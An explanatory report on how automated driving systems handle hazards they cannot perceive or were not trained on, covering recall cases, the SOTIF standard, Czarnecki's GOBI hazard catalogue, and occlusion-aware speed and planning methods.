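# How automated vehicles should respond to hazards they cannot perceive or were not trained on

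## What it means for a hazard to be outside a vehicle's perception or training

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. Robotaxis are the best-known examples, and Waymo runs more of them than any other US operator. By May 2026 its cars were making over half a million trips a week, according to a spokesperson cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

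*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) lists incidents in which robotaxis and partly automated cars hit unusual debris or drove over downed power lines or a fire crew's pressurised hose. Such incidents sometimes happen because the car did not see the hazard or had never encountered one like it, which is how people tend to explain them. In other cases the car had detected the hazard and drove on anyway, and more sensors or training examples may do little to prevent that.

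### From sensors to steering

Developers divide the work in different ways, but Waymo's published descriptions give a fair picture of the stages.

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the three main kinds of sensor on Waymo's cars. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the three-dimensional shape of whatever reflects them. Cameras capture the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks how fast things are moving, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar make up for part of the loss when something limits a camera's view. The cars also use a detailed stored map, which shows the road as it was when the company last updated the map.

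The vehicle next has to recognize what its sensors detect. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that do this. One merges camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce labelled objects, such as a cyclist or a parked truck. The other is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini to interpret rare and complicated scenes. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment and is poor at spatial reasoning, so it supplies hints to the faster software.

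The system then predicts many possible paths for each car, cyclist and pedestrian. Finally, the planner chooses a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed along it. Waymo adds a separate validation layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. This is a sensible safeguard, but where the layer relies on the same labelled objects as the planner, neither would detect a hazard missing from those objects.

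Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. One robotaxi's ODD might include city streets and rain but exclude freeways and snow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) counts the state of the vehicle as part of the ODD, including what its sensors can perceive. If the car leaves its ODD, or ice blocks a sensor, a person in the car has to take over at Level 3 on the usual scale of driving automation. At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi, the ADS must handle the problem without a person taking over, and if it cannot finish the trip it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

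An operational design domain (ODD) protects only against conditions that someone thought to specify and that the automated driving system (ADS) can detect. A street inside the mapped area, in permitted weather, can still have a fallen power line across it.

### Five ways a hazard gets past the system

A hazard can be hidden, unmeasurable, unfamiliar, misjudged or outranked. Real incidents often mix these, but they call for different repairs.

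A hazard can be outside a vehicle's perception because it is hidden or out of range. If a child behind a parked van is about to run into the road and none of the car's sensors has a line of sight to the child, the sensor data contains nothing about the child. The same is true of a stalled car beyond the lidar's range. Human drivers have this problem too. ISO describes the scene perceived by either a vehicle or a human driver as an incomplete and uncertain projection of what is there. A car can also lose sight of something it has already seen. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which its car had followed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

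Some hazards are in full view of a vehicle's sensors, but the sensors cannot measure what makes them dangerous. Lidar measures shape, cameras measure light and radar mainly measures distance and speed. None of them measures how little the tyres will grip on a bridge covered in clear ice, or how deep the water is in a flooded dip. Redundancy does not help much when every sensor lacks the same measurement. The system has to infer the danger from something else, such as the air temperature, the map or the behaviour of the car in front. Both these hazards and hidden ones are *unseen hazards*, meaning that the sensors do not register the danger.

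A vehicle can sense a hazard that its training did not prepare it for. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. The cameras and lidar detect the ball, but the software has no good precedent for it. Engineers call such an unfamiliar hazard "out-of-distribution" because it falls outside the statistical range of the data they used to train the system.

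In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry days and wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the two groups of data, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far from both, so the system has no basis for a response. Ordinary objects can also be unfamiliar if the training data left them out. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction zones. A scene can also be new because it combines familiar objects in an unfamiliar way. A stop sign on a fixed pole means stop and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, but a stop sign on a loose pole held by a construction worker means stay stopped until the worker turns the sign.

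Rare hazards are hard to cover by collecting more data, because even a large sample may contain no examples of them. Koopman compares the problem to learning about the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has only about a 1 in 300 chance of including the most important outcome. Road hazards are worse in one respect, because there are so many kinds of them. As an illustration, since nobody knows the real figures, suppose there were 10,000 kinds of strange event, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 200 a week, most of them new to it at first. Koopman adds that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations, so the car may not detect that it is facing something beyond its abilities.

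A vehicle can recognise a hazard but misjudge it. If a car is on fire at the side of the road and the lane beside it is empty, software that looks only for free space will drive past the flames. Waymo uses this example to explain why it added a vision-language model, which can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. The error is in the *hazard classification*, the system's current judgement of what a hazard is, how likely it is to be there and how dangerous it is. The first two parts can be right even when the third is badly wrong. The San Antonio flood of April 2026 seems to be another example. The Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

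A vehicle's software can recognise a hazard but rank another goal above responding to it. The clearest case involves a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off while children might still be crossing. Waymo described this sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

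The car had recognised the bus and had begun to respond correctly. A wrong prediction then triggered a rule about courtesy to buses, and the software let that rule override the rule about stopping for them. Waymo's fix changed the rules' order of priority. It is unclear whether the fix worked. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026, and most of the violations that prompted it came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, The Straits Times reported.

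### Which of these are failures of perception or training

Strictly speaking, only hidden, unmeasurable and unfamiliar hazards lie outside a vehicle's perception or training. In the other two cases, the system received the information but gave it too little weight. Several of the failures reported in 2026 look like this, including the flood and the later school-bus violations. The freeway closures are a mixed case because Waymo, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), blamed misplaced priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a second recall over closed lanes still had no final fix at the end of November.

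Koopman would not accept this division. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, so a vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met one. This broad definition stops companies from excusing a failure by calling the situation rare. School buses are common, for example, and failures around them still matter. But the definition also makes every error a training error, which hides what an engineer needs to know. A car approaching a parked van needs to slow down, while a car that encounters a disco ball needs a way to detect that its labels are unreliable. The software that drove past school buses had its priorities in the wrong order, and training it on another thousand pictures of buses might not have fixed that. Koopman concedes that retraining can fail to fix a known problem, and he cites a *Wired* report about a school district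 that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for its buses.

Recall filings probably make misjudged and outranked hazards look more common than they are. A car that detects deep water and drives into it records both facts, but a car that passes within a metre of a hidden child without detecting the child may record nothing unusual. The filings also contain the manufacturer's own diagnosis, and nearly all the detailed filings cited here come from one company.

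### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Engineers had a framework for such failures before robotaxis became common. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a fault in the code. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that behave dangerously without such a malfunction.

ISO attributes the danger to a *functional insufficiency* combined with a *triggering condition*. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a scenario that sets off the harmful reaction. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The weakness is the poor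 accuracy of the recognition software, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance on that stretch of road led to the mistake. In the case of the child behind the van, the van is the triggering condition and the blocked view is the weakness. The standard also covers the school-bus failure, since it includes unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms among the causes it lists. It therefore covers all five kinds of failure, including those in which perception worked.

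The SOTIF standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* sets out the four resulting areas, and a draft of the standard from ISO labels the most troublesome one, unknown hazardous scenarios, Area 3. Developers try to shrink Area 3 by finding these scenarios and then changing the system or restricting where it drives. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines the aim as proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones. That likelihood is always an estimate, because developers can't count scenarios that nobody has thought of.

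"Known" here means known to the developer, whether or not the vehicle perceives the hazard. Every developer knows that children run out from behind vans, so this is a known scenario even when the car cannot see the particular child. Waymo's engineers were also familiar with stopped school buses, but until the autumn of 2025 they did not know about the sequence in which a new prediction method set off an old courtesy rule. An unknown hazardous scenario can therefore involve an ordinary object, and a list of strange objects would not have revealed the school bus scenario.

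### Three questions

When an ADS cannot tell what is in front of it, or whether anything is there, it can slow down, stop, take another route or call for remote assistance. Remote staff can answer the vehicle's queries or suggest a path, but they do not steer it. Each option has drawbacks. Stopping for every puddle, for example, blocks traffic and risks a rear-end collision, but a car that never stops for puddles will eventually drive into deep water.

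Czarnecki treats the behaviour of a licensed, alert and unimpaired driver as an important reference for judging a vehicle's response, close to the "reasonable person" of the law. This works well enough when human and machine face the same difficulty, as they do at the parked van. The comparison is less clear for a disco ball, which is difficult only for the machine, or for a pedestrian in thick fog, whom radar may detect before any human driver could.

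Roadside equipment and other vehicles can send warnings by radio, known as V2X, and police officers, road workers and remote staff can give instructions. Any of these might change the ADS's classification of what a hazard is, how likely it is or how dangerous it is. An ADS cannot obey every warning, because some will be false alarms. How much a true warning helps depends on what went wrong. A warning may be the only evidence a car gets of ice around a bend, but a message that there is a school bus ahead would help little if the car has already recognised the bus and is moving off anyway.

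## Listing foreseeable hazards before the vehicle drives

Engineers prepare for strange hazards largely by listing what the vehicle might meet, deciding what it should do in each case, and then building and testing for that. Driving data alone gives them a poor list. According to Czarnecki, public datasets from automated vehicles show mostly uneventful traffic, and even studies that record ordinary drivers for months or years often contain only dozens of crashes and serious near-crashes. In 2026 he published an alternative called GOBI, a guideword- and ontology-based method for finding road hazards.

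### Building the list

GOBI starts with an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary of the things that can be on or near a road and how they relate. For example, a cover is part of a manhole, and a dump truck is a kind of truck. Czarnecki published the original version in 2018 and kept extending it. It covers roads, signs, vehicles, pedestrians and animals, as well as other things that can intrude on traffic, such as weather, power lines, festivals and aircraft.

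The second step pairs these elements with guidewords from a published list of nearly 100. Some guidewords describe departures from what is normal ("unsecured", "illegal"), some describe inherent dangers ("exploding", "collapsing"), and others describe extremes or oddities ("oversize", "exotic"). For example, pairing "unsecured" with "cargo" gives a load that may fall off the truck ahead. An analyst would discard pairs that make no sense, such as "fishtailing" with "manhole", and pairs that could not occur where the vehicle will drive. The remaining pairs are candidate *hazardous conditions*. Czarnecki defines hazardous conditions as those that create or increase the risk of a crash or another safety problem, such as blocking emergency crews, and that therefore need recognition and a response.

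"Exploding" and "manhole" describe a real hazard, though they sound like another pair to discard. Gas from smouldering cable insulation or a leaking main can build up underground and ignite. Firefighters in New York City responded to almost 4,000 such explosions from 2009 to 2018, according to a news report that Czarnecki cites.

In the third step, the analyst works out what such an explosion could do to a vehicle and how the vehicle should respond. The blast can overturn a car or drive the cover through its floor. A heavy cover can also fly tens of metres into the air and land on traffic. Other drivers may brake or swerve, and the explosion leaves an open hole in the road. Smoke sometimes comes out of the cover's vents for minutes beforehand, which makes it a useful warning. The sample analysis therefore lists these tasks for an automated vehicle: detect the smoke, anticipate an explosion,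 track the cover and debris if one happens, take another route and report the hazard to a traffic management system. The list oddly omits slowing down, which comes first in the advice for human drivers. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped draft these analyses, and omissions like this one give engineers good reason to check them closely.

The last two steps are to find public recordings of the hazard and to label them. The analyst checks that each recording is genuine, for example against news reports, then notes where and when it was made and which hazardous conditions it shows. A search for one hazard often turns up others. The catalogue now has 11 manhole conditions, including a bouncing cover, a surge of water and a pedestrian climbing out. The analyst adds new finds to the ontology, may derive new guidewords from them, and sometimes has to relabel older recordings.

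Labelling also shows how hazards cluster. In a dashcam video from a freeway in Burlington, Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers into oncoming traffic. Czarnecki's labels include 11 hazardous conditions within less than four seconds of footage, among them a dust cloud and detached vehicle parts.

### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. The conditions range from lava flows and skydivers landing on the road to tailgating and failure to signal, and include the fallen power lines and pressurised hoses that robotaxis have driven over. The total is only a rough measure of coverage because some entries nearly repeat each other, such as two for a dump truck with its bucket raised, listed under slightly different names.

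Only about 100 of the conditions came from the systematic first pass of pairing words. Czarnecki added the other 250 or so while finding and analysing video recordings.

People tend to share videos of startling events, which helps developers find rare hazards. Czarnecki cites an estimate that 30% of US vehicles have a dashcam, far more cameras than any robotaxi fleet could carry. But the same bias makes the collection useless for estimating how often anything happens. Videos of people riding on the outside of moving cars are easy to find, while hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake from a bridge, so developers can't use video counts to decide which of the 347 conditions to deal with first. Priority depends on likelihood and severity, and for many of the conditions nobody has population figures. Likelihood also varies by region. Riding on the roof of a van is fairly common in parts of South-East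 Asia and Africa but very unusual in North America. Czarnecki expects developers to fall back on expert judgement and coarse categories of likelihood, and leaves a better method to future work.

Like recall filings, the recordings are likely to under-represent unseen hazards, because drivers don't upload videos of hazards they never noticed. Most of the drivers in the videos are human, so the collection will seldom reveal which ordinary things confuse only software, such as the yellow clothing in Koopman's example. Czarnecki accepts that some hazards are specific to automation, but he is mainly concerned with situations that developers never considered.

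### HAZOP, STPA and UL 4600

Engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s as a structured brainstorming exercise for teams, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). The team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to parts of a design and considers what would follow. A team doing a HAZOP of a robotaxi might uncover the danger of a late braking command, but would have no particular reason to consider manholes. GOBI instead applies its guidewords to the world outside the vehicle.

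Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits problems that arise inside the system without a breakdown. In *STPA Handbook*, Nancy Leveson, who developed the method, attributes some accidents to unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, model what controls what, identify unsafe control actions and then work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe because the controller does not provide it, provides it when it should not, gets the timing or order wrong, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

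Waymo's school-bus failure fits the last of these categories, since the car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. An analyst who asked why "stay stopped" might end early could have found the conflict with the rule about blocking buses, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Using GOBI would probably not have revealed the conflict, because its catalogue treats failure to stop for a school bus as something another driver might do. Czarnecki recommends using GOBI first to find hazards on the road, and then STPA to study how the vehicle's own control could go wrong when it meets them.

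UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, is for judging a *safety case*, the argument and evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Each clause has prompts for the developer to consider, graded from mandatory to recommended, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of compiling it, according to a description from ANSI, the US standards body. A developer could therefore use GOBI to fill in much of the log and UL 4600 to check the resulting safety case for gaps.

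### Four ways to treat a listed hazard

Adding a hazard to a catalogue does not change how a vehicle drives. For each entry, a designer can train the software to recognise the hazard, write a rule for it, exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD) or rely on a general fallback.

Training suits hazards whose appearance varies too much to describe exactly. Smoke from a manhole may be thick or thin, and the software has to distinguish it from the harmless steam from many New York streets. Enough examples are hard to get. Czarnecki's catalogue has fewer than four recordings per condition on average, although many recordings show several conditions. The recordings come from single cameras, with no matching lidar or radar data. This may be enough to test whether a system recognises a hazard, but it is probably too little to train one.

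Writing a rule takes fewer examples. An engineer can specify once that the car must not drive over a fire hose, and an inspector can check that the rule is there. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a sample table that pairs hazards with responses. For a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, the responses are to yield, decelerate and stop. The table has no row for debris or animals, although the accompanying list of objects includes both. The car must also perceive a hazard before it can apply the rule for it, and rules can conflict with each other, as happened with the school buses.

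A company whose vehicle cannot handle snow can exclude snow from the ODD, but the vehicle still has to detect when it starts snowing. The EU regulation requires an ADS to recognise the boundaries of its ODD, anticipate leaving it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches a boundary. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to making safety cases for autonomous systems, likewise has separate activities for assuring that the system recognises the ODD boundary and for validating what the system does outside the ODD.

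Exclusion therefore works best for conditions that an operator can know about before the trip. On July 4, 2026, a fireworks display in San Francisco caused severe congestion, and some observers suggested that Waymo's cars had made it worse. Validas, a company that sells help with safety cases, uses the episode to argue that detecting a departure from the ODD is now harder than defining the ODD, but it offers no evidence that the cars had left theirs. An operator can look up the date of a large fireworks display and keep its cars away, but it could avoid exploding manholes only by excluding much of New York.

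A general fallback does not depend on knowing what the hazard is, so it can work for hazards that nobody listed. For instance, the car might avoid any solid object in its path and slow down when its sensors give conflicting readings. Similarly, the EU regulation requires the automated driving system to brake or steer to avoid a suddenly appearing obstacle, such as debris or a lost load, where the collision is reasonably foreseeable. But one response will not suit every hazard. A car that stops whenever it detects smoke, for example, could stop on top of the manhole the smoke is coming from.

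For a serious hazard, a designer would normally combine these treatments. In the manhole case, the car could have a trained smoke detector, a rule to keep its distance from a smoking cover, and a fallback for avoiding a cover already lying in the road.

### Whether broad categories can make up for an incomplete list

No list of hazards can be complete, and Czarnecki agrees. In his own work, the first pass through the ontology produced less than a third of the conditions now in the catalogue. Hazards can also occur together, and the 347 conditions could form about 60,000 pairs, even before considering the weather or the time of day.

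He replies that a broad category can cover members that nobody has listed. The disco ball from Ed Olson's example is not in the catalogue, but "pedestrian transporting unusual object on roadway" is. To handle that category, a car needs to recognise a person, allow for the extra shape and leave enough room, which it can do without knowing about disco balls.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes this approach further for automated parking. It requires a parking system travelling at no more than 30 km/h to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers place an object representing that road user behind curves and on ramps, and the object's size matters more in this test than exactly what it is.

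Broad categories are less helpful when their members look alike but need different responses. A fallen power line, a fire hose and a loose rope are all long, thin objects on the road. A car can usually drive over the rope, but it should not drive over the hose and should stay well away from the power line. Treating all three as power lines will cause many unnecessary stops, while treating them all as rope may kill someone. A category also gives little protection when the sensors cannot measure what makes its members dangerous, as with clear ice.

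Czarnecki's reply therefore holds where the members of a category share a feature that the vehicle can detect and a response that suits them all. It is unclear how often this is true. Czarnecki does not report how many of the 250 or so later discoveries already belonged to a category from the first pass. That count would be one way to find out, and a better guide to coverage than the length of the list.

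### How a catalogue affects blame

The 2022 EU regulation requires an ADS to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in the ODD". It counts scenarios involving unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability as critical, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the requirement merely by showing that an event was rare.

Whether a hazard is foreseeable depends partly on what people have already recorded. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) describes an approach to international vehicle rules that draws foreseeable scenarios from sources such as accident data. Under this approach, a crash that one company did not expect becomes foreseeable for other companies once it is in the data. A public catalogue with videos also makes hazards foreseeable before they have caused an automated vehicle to crash. A manufacturer would now struggle to argue that nobody could have expected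 an exploding manhole, however much or little weight a court gave to foreseeability in a negligence case.

Czarnecki suggests that regulators could require companies to show that their vehicles behave properly under the conditions listed in the catalogue. But he would hold an automated vehicle to this standard only where a skilful, alert and unimpaired human driver could handle the hazard. Manhole explosions may be foreseeable in general, but no driver could prevent a collision if a manhole exploded directly under the car without any smoke beforehand. The draft international wording that Balcombe quotes is similarly limited to accidents that are both foreseeable and preventable.

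Manufacturers could also use a catalogue as an excuse by treating any hazard missing from it as unforeseeable. The EU regulation partly guards against this by advising them to test critical scenarios across foreseeable values, such as speeds and distances, and not only those in existing databases. A company may still be tempted to keep its own hazard log short, because a hazard it wrote down and then ignored would look worse after a crash than one it never mentioned. EU approval authorities can inspect the manufacturer's hazard analysis but may not notice what it leaves out.

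Such omissions matter more when regulators rely heavily on the manufacturer's own safety case, as the draft UN rules did in March 2026, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. An inspector with an independent catalogue could at least require the company to explain how it had dealt with each entry that applies to the vehicle's ODD.

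## Choosing a speed when part of the road is hidden

No sensor on the car can detect a child behind a parked van until the child steps out, but the car can detect the van and work out which part of the road it hides. The car can then steer further from the van, or drive slowly enough to stop for whatever comes out. Slowing down is also a good general fallback because the distance a car needs to stop doesn't depend on what the hazard is.

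### Stopping distance and sight distance

A car's stopping distance is the ground it covers before the brakes take hold plus the ground it covers while braking. At speed v, with reaction time t and steady deceleration a, the total is

d = vt + v²/2a

If the car has a clear view for a distance s, it can stop in time only if d is no greater than s. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the greatest safe speed:

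v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

Suppose a bend leaves 15 m of visible road and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A system that reacts in 0.5 seconds can travel at about 41 km/h and still stop within that distance. A system or driver that needs 1.5 seconds to react can travel at only about 27 km/h.

These figures assume a stationary obstacle at the far edge of the visible road. An oncoming car on a narrow lane would use up part of the 15 m, so the safe speed would be lower. The figures also assume good grip. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) notes that in winter a car may brake at less than 1 m/s². At 1 m/s², the two safe speeds fall to 18 and 15 km/h, so the quicker reaction adds only 3 km/h.

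### Whether a faster reaction should buy speed or margin

A designer can use a system's half-second reaction time in two ways. The car can pass the bend at 41 km/h and need all 15 m to stop, which on paper makes it as safe as the slower-reacting driver at 27 km/h. Or the car can pass at 27 km/h, stop in under 8 m and have more than 7 m to spare.

Driving at the higher speed gets passengers there sooner and holds up less traffic, but it relies heavily on an accurate estimate of the reaction time. If the car is doing 41 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, it travels 17 m before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at full speed. At 27 km/h, the same delay would use up the margin, but the car would still stop just in time.

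Such a delay is plausible. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a perception system may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track a newly visible road user, but they allow one second for everything that happens before the car responds. An unfamiliar object could take longer, for instance if the software keeps changing its label and the planner waits for a stable one. An ADS that brakes for any solid object before identifying it would keep more of its advantage, but it would also have more false alarms.

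The sight distance s should be the distance at which the system reliably recognises the hazard in question, which can be much shorter than the sensor's range. For example, a lidar may detect a truck at 200 m but a fallen wire only at 15 m. It therefore seems sensible to apply the margin by default, and to allow higher speeds only where tests on both ordinary and unusual objects show that the system recognises them quickly.

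### Assured clear distance ahead

Several US states have turned this arithmetic into a traffic rule. *Section 4511.21* of the Ohio Revised Code prohibits driving too fast to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". In *Erdman v. Mestrovich* (1951), the Ohio Supreme Court explained that this distance changes constantly as the car moves, and that it extends to the limit of the driver's vision or to any closer discernible obstruction in the lane.

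Ohio's courts have applied the rule strictly in bad weather and on hills. The Ohio Court of Appeals said in *State v. Klein* (1998) that snow and ice are no excuse, because a driver must be able to stop under the prevailing conditions. In *Smith v. Durst* (Bacon, 1960), a man drove over the crest of a hill in drizzle, tapping his brakes, and found a truck in the road. He argued that the truck had entered his path suddenly, but the judge held that he had plainly broken the rule.

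The main exception is for an obstruction that suddenly enters the clear distance through no fault of the driver. The others follow from what a claimant has to prove. In a case about a driver who hit a steer standing in the road, the Ohio Court of Appeals (2000) listed four elements: the object was ahead in the driver's path, was stationary or moving in the same direction, did not appear suddenly, and was reasonably discernible. Courts use the same test when a driver hits a person. Bakshi (2024), in *The Court of Appeals of Ohio, Fourth District, Affirmed the Trial Court's Summary Judgment*, describes a case in which an injured pedestrian had to prove all four elements and lost.

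The rule suits a stalled truck beyond a crest much better than a child behind a van, because a child who runs out from the side, as one did in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica in January 2026, appears suddenly and is not moving in the car's direction. The driver still has to obey the vaguer half of the Ohio statute, which forbids any speed "greater or less than is reasonable or proper". That phrase prohibits driving too slowly as well as too fast, and a programmer cannot put it straight into a planner.

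### How planners treat hidden areas

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules associated with the company Mobileye, is meant to define "reasonable" precisely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the worst case, in which any hidden spot might contain a road user moving at any possible speed. It then defines certain situations as unreasonable and lets the car ignore them.

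When a car edges out from behind a building onto a main road, there could always be another car just out of view, travelling fast enough to hit it. A car that assumed the worst would therefore never pull out. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets the car assume that hidden traffic stays below a maximum speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. The car must still approach slowly enough to be safe from anything travelling within that limit.

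The other kind could arise only if someone had already broken the rules. A car on a highway at 30 m/s, braking at 10 m/s², needs 45 m to stop, not counting its reaction time. If it had to allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the vehicle it is following, it would have to stay at least 45 m back. Under RSS, it can assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that vehicle swerves round a stopped car at the last moment, the car behind may be unable to avoid a crash, but it is not responsible under RSS.

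RSS treats a hidden pedestrian like hidden traffic and lets the car assume that the pedestrian will not step into its path. This makes driving past parked vehicles practical, but mostly by ignoring the risk that someone will step out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can happen if every road user follows the RSS rules, but small children can't be relied on to follow them.

Graubohm and colleagues also find the RSS position contradictory. In a 2018 document, Mobileye clears the car of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area only if the car stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues work out that a car might have to pass hidden areas at under 10 km/h to meet these conditions, although RSS treats such caution as too defensive.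 They add that RSS is mainly meant to exclude responsibility, which is a different aim from keeping the risk acceptably low.

Another approach is to place imaginary road users in the hidden space. The method in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) assumes one relevant "phantom" vehicle in each connected stretch of hidden lane. It also allows for phantom pedestrians, who can be anywhere. A planner can then predict a phantom's movements much as it would a visible car's. The most important phantom is often the one at the edge of view, because it could emerge soonest.

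*Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) uses known road layouts to estimate the risk from unseen vehicles. In simulated intersections with up to five other vehicles, its method had a collision rate 4.8 times lower than a baseline method's. But a planner that considers only a few hypothetical hidden vehicles, or only likely ones, can miss the combination of position and speed that would lead to a collision.

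A *reachable set* contains every position that a hidden road user could occupy at a given moment, within stated limits on speed and acceleration. If the car's planned path and its emergency stop both stay clear of the set, the car cannot hit a hidden road user that keeps to those limits. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) reports that this method prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios while the car kept moving through traffic.

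The set of places a hidden car could be grows over time, because the car could have driven further, but using what the sensors saw earlier can keep the set small. If the sensors saw an empty side street a second ago and a bus now blocks the view, any car there must have arrived within that second. The guarantee usually rules out only collisions that happen while the automated car is moving. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) points out that other traffic may still be unable to avoid a car that has stopped in its way.

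*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines a reachable set with an ordinary prediction. The planner generates many speed profiles and keeps those that pass two tests. The car must avoid a collision if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from the hidden area. It must also be able to brake to a stop at the end of each step, whatever the hidden road users do within their limits. From the remaining profiles, the planner picks the one that best balances a smooth ride against staying close to the desired speed. If no profile passes, the car carries out the emergency stop that it checked in the previous planning cycle.

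They simulated the same kind of situation as in *Smith v. Durst*, a stationary car beyond a crest. The automated car had a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and could brake at 5 m/s², while its view ahead shrank from 50 m to 15 m. It needed about 25 m to stop from that speed, allowing for a delay of 0.2 seconds. A version that considered only visible traffic could not stop in time. A second version, with a safety filter that checked for hidden cars, braked hard at the last moment whether or not a car was there. If the road turned out to be clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter stepped in again. The full planner slowed down in advance and also stopped in time.

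In this test, planning ahead made the ride smoother but prevented no more collisions than the filter did. Smoothness still matters for safety, because braking suddenly when the road ahead is empty can cause a rear-end crash. The simulation had a single lane, and the vehicle perfectly perceived everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest also treating the outer edge of the visible area as hidden, to allow for imperfect sensors.

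### An experiment with hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) compared cautious planners with ordinary ones in simulation. They inserted a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and revealed it at a chosen moment. A program searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. This showed which collisions a car could avoid by reacting once the hazard was visible and which it could avoid only by seeing the hazard earlier.

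The results below compare three versions of a simple planner in 145 encounters where the search found no way to avoid a collision after the hazard became visible. The ordinary version responded only to visible traffic, the second drove more slowly, and the third also planned for imaginary hidden hazards. The distances are the median each version travelled in four seconds with the inserted hazard removed, and they show how much less progress the second and third versions made.

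| Hidden road user | Measure | Ordinary | Slower | Imagined hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (61 tests) | Collisions | 100% | 11.6% | 23.7% |
| | Distance | 40.9 m | 23.9 m | 17.1 m |
| Cyclist (53 tests) | Collisions | 100% | 21.2% | 32.6% |
| | Distance | 42.8 m | 24.1 m | 20.8 m |
| Vehicle (31 tests) | Collisions | 100% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| | Distance | 62.7 m | 36.7 m | 49.3 m |

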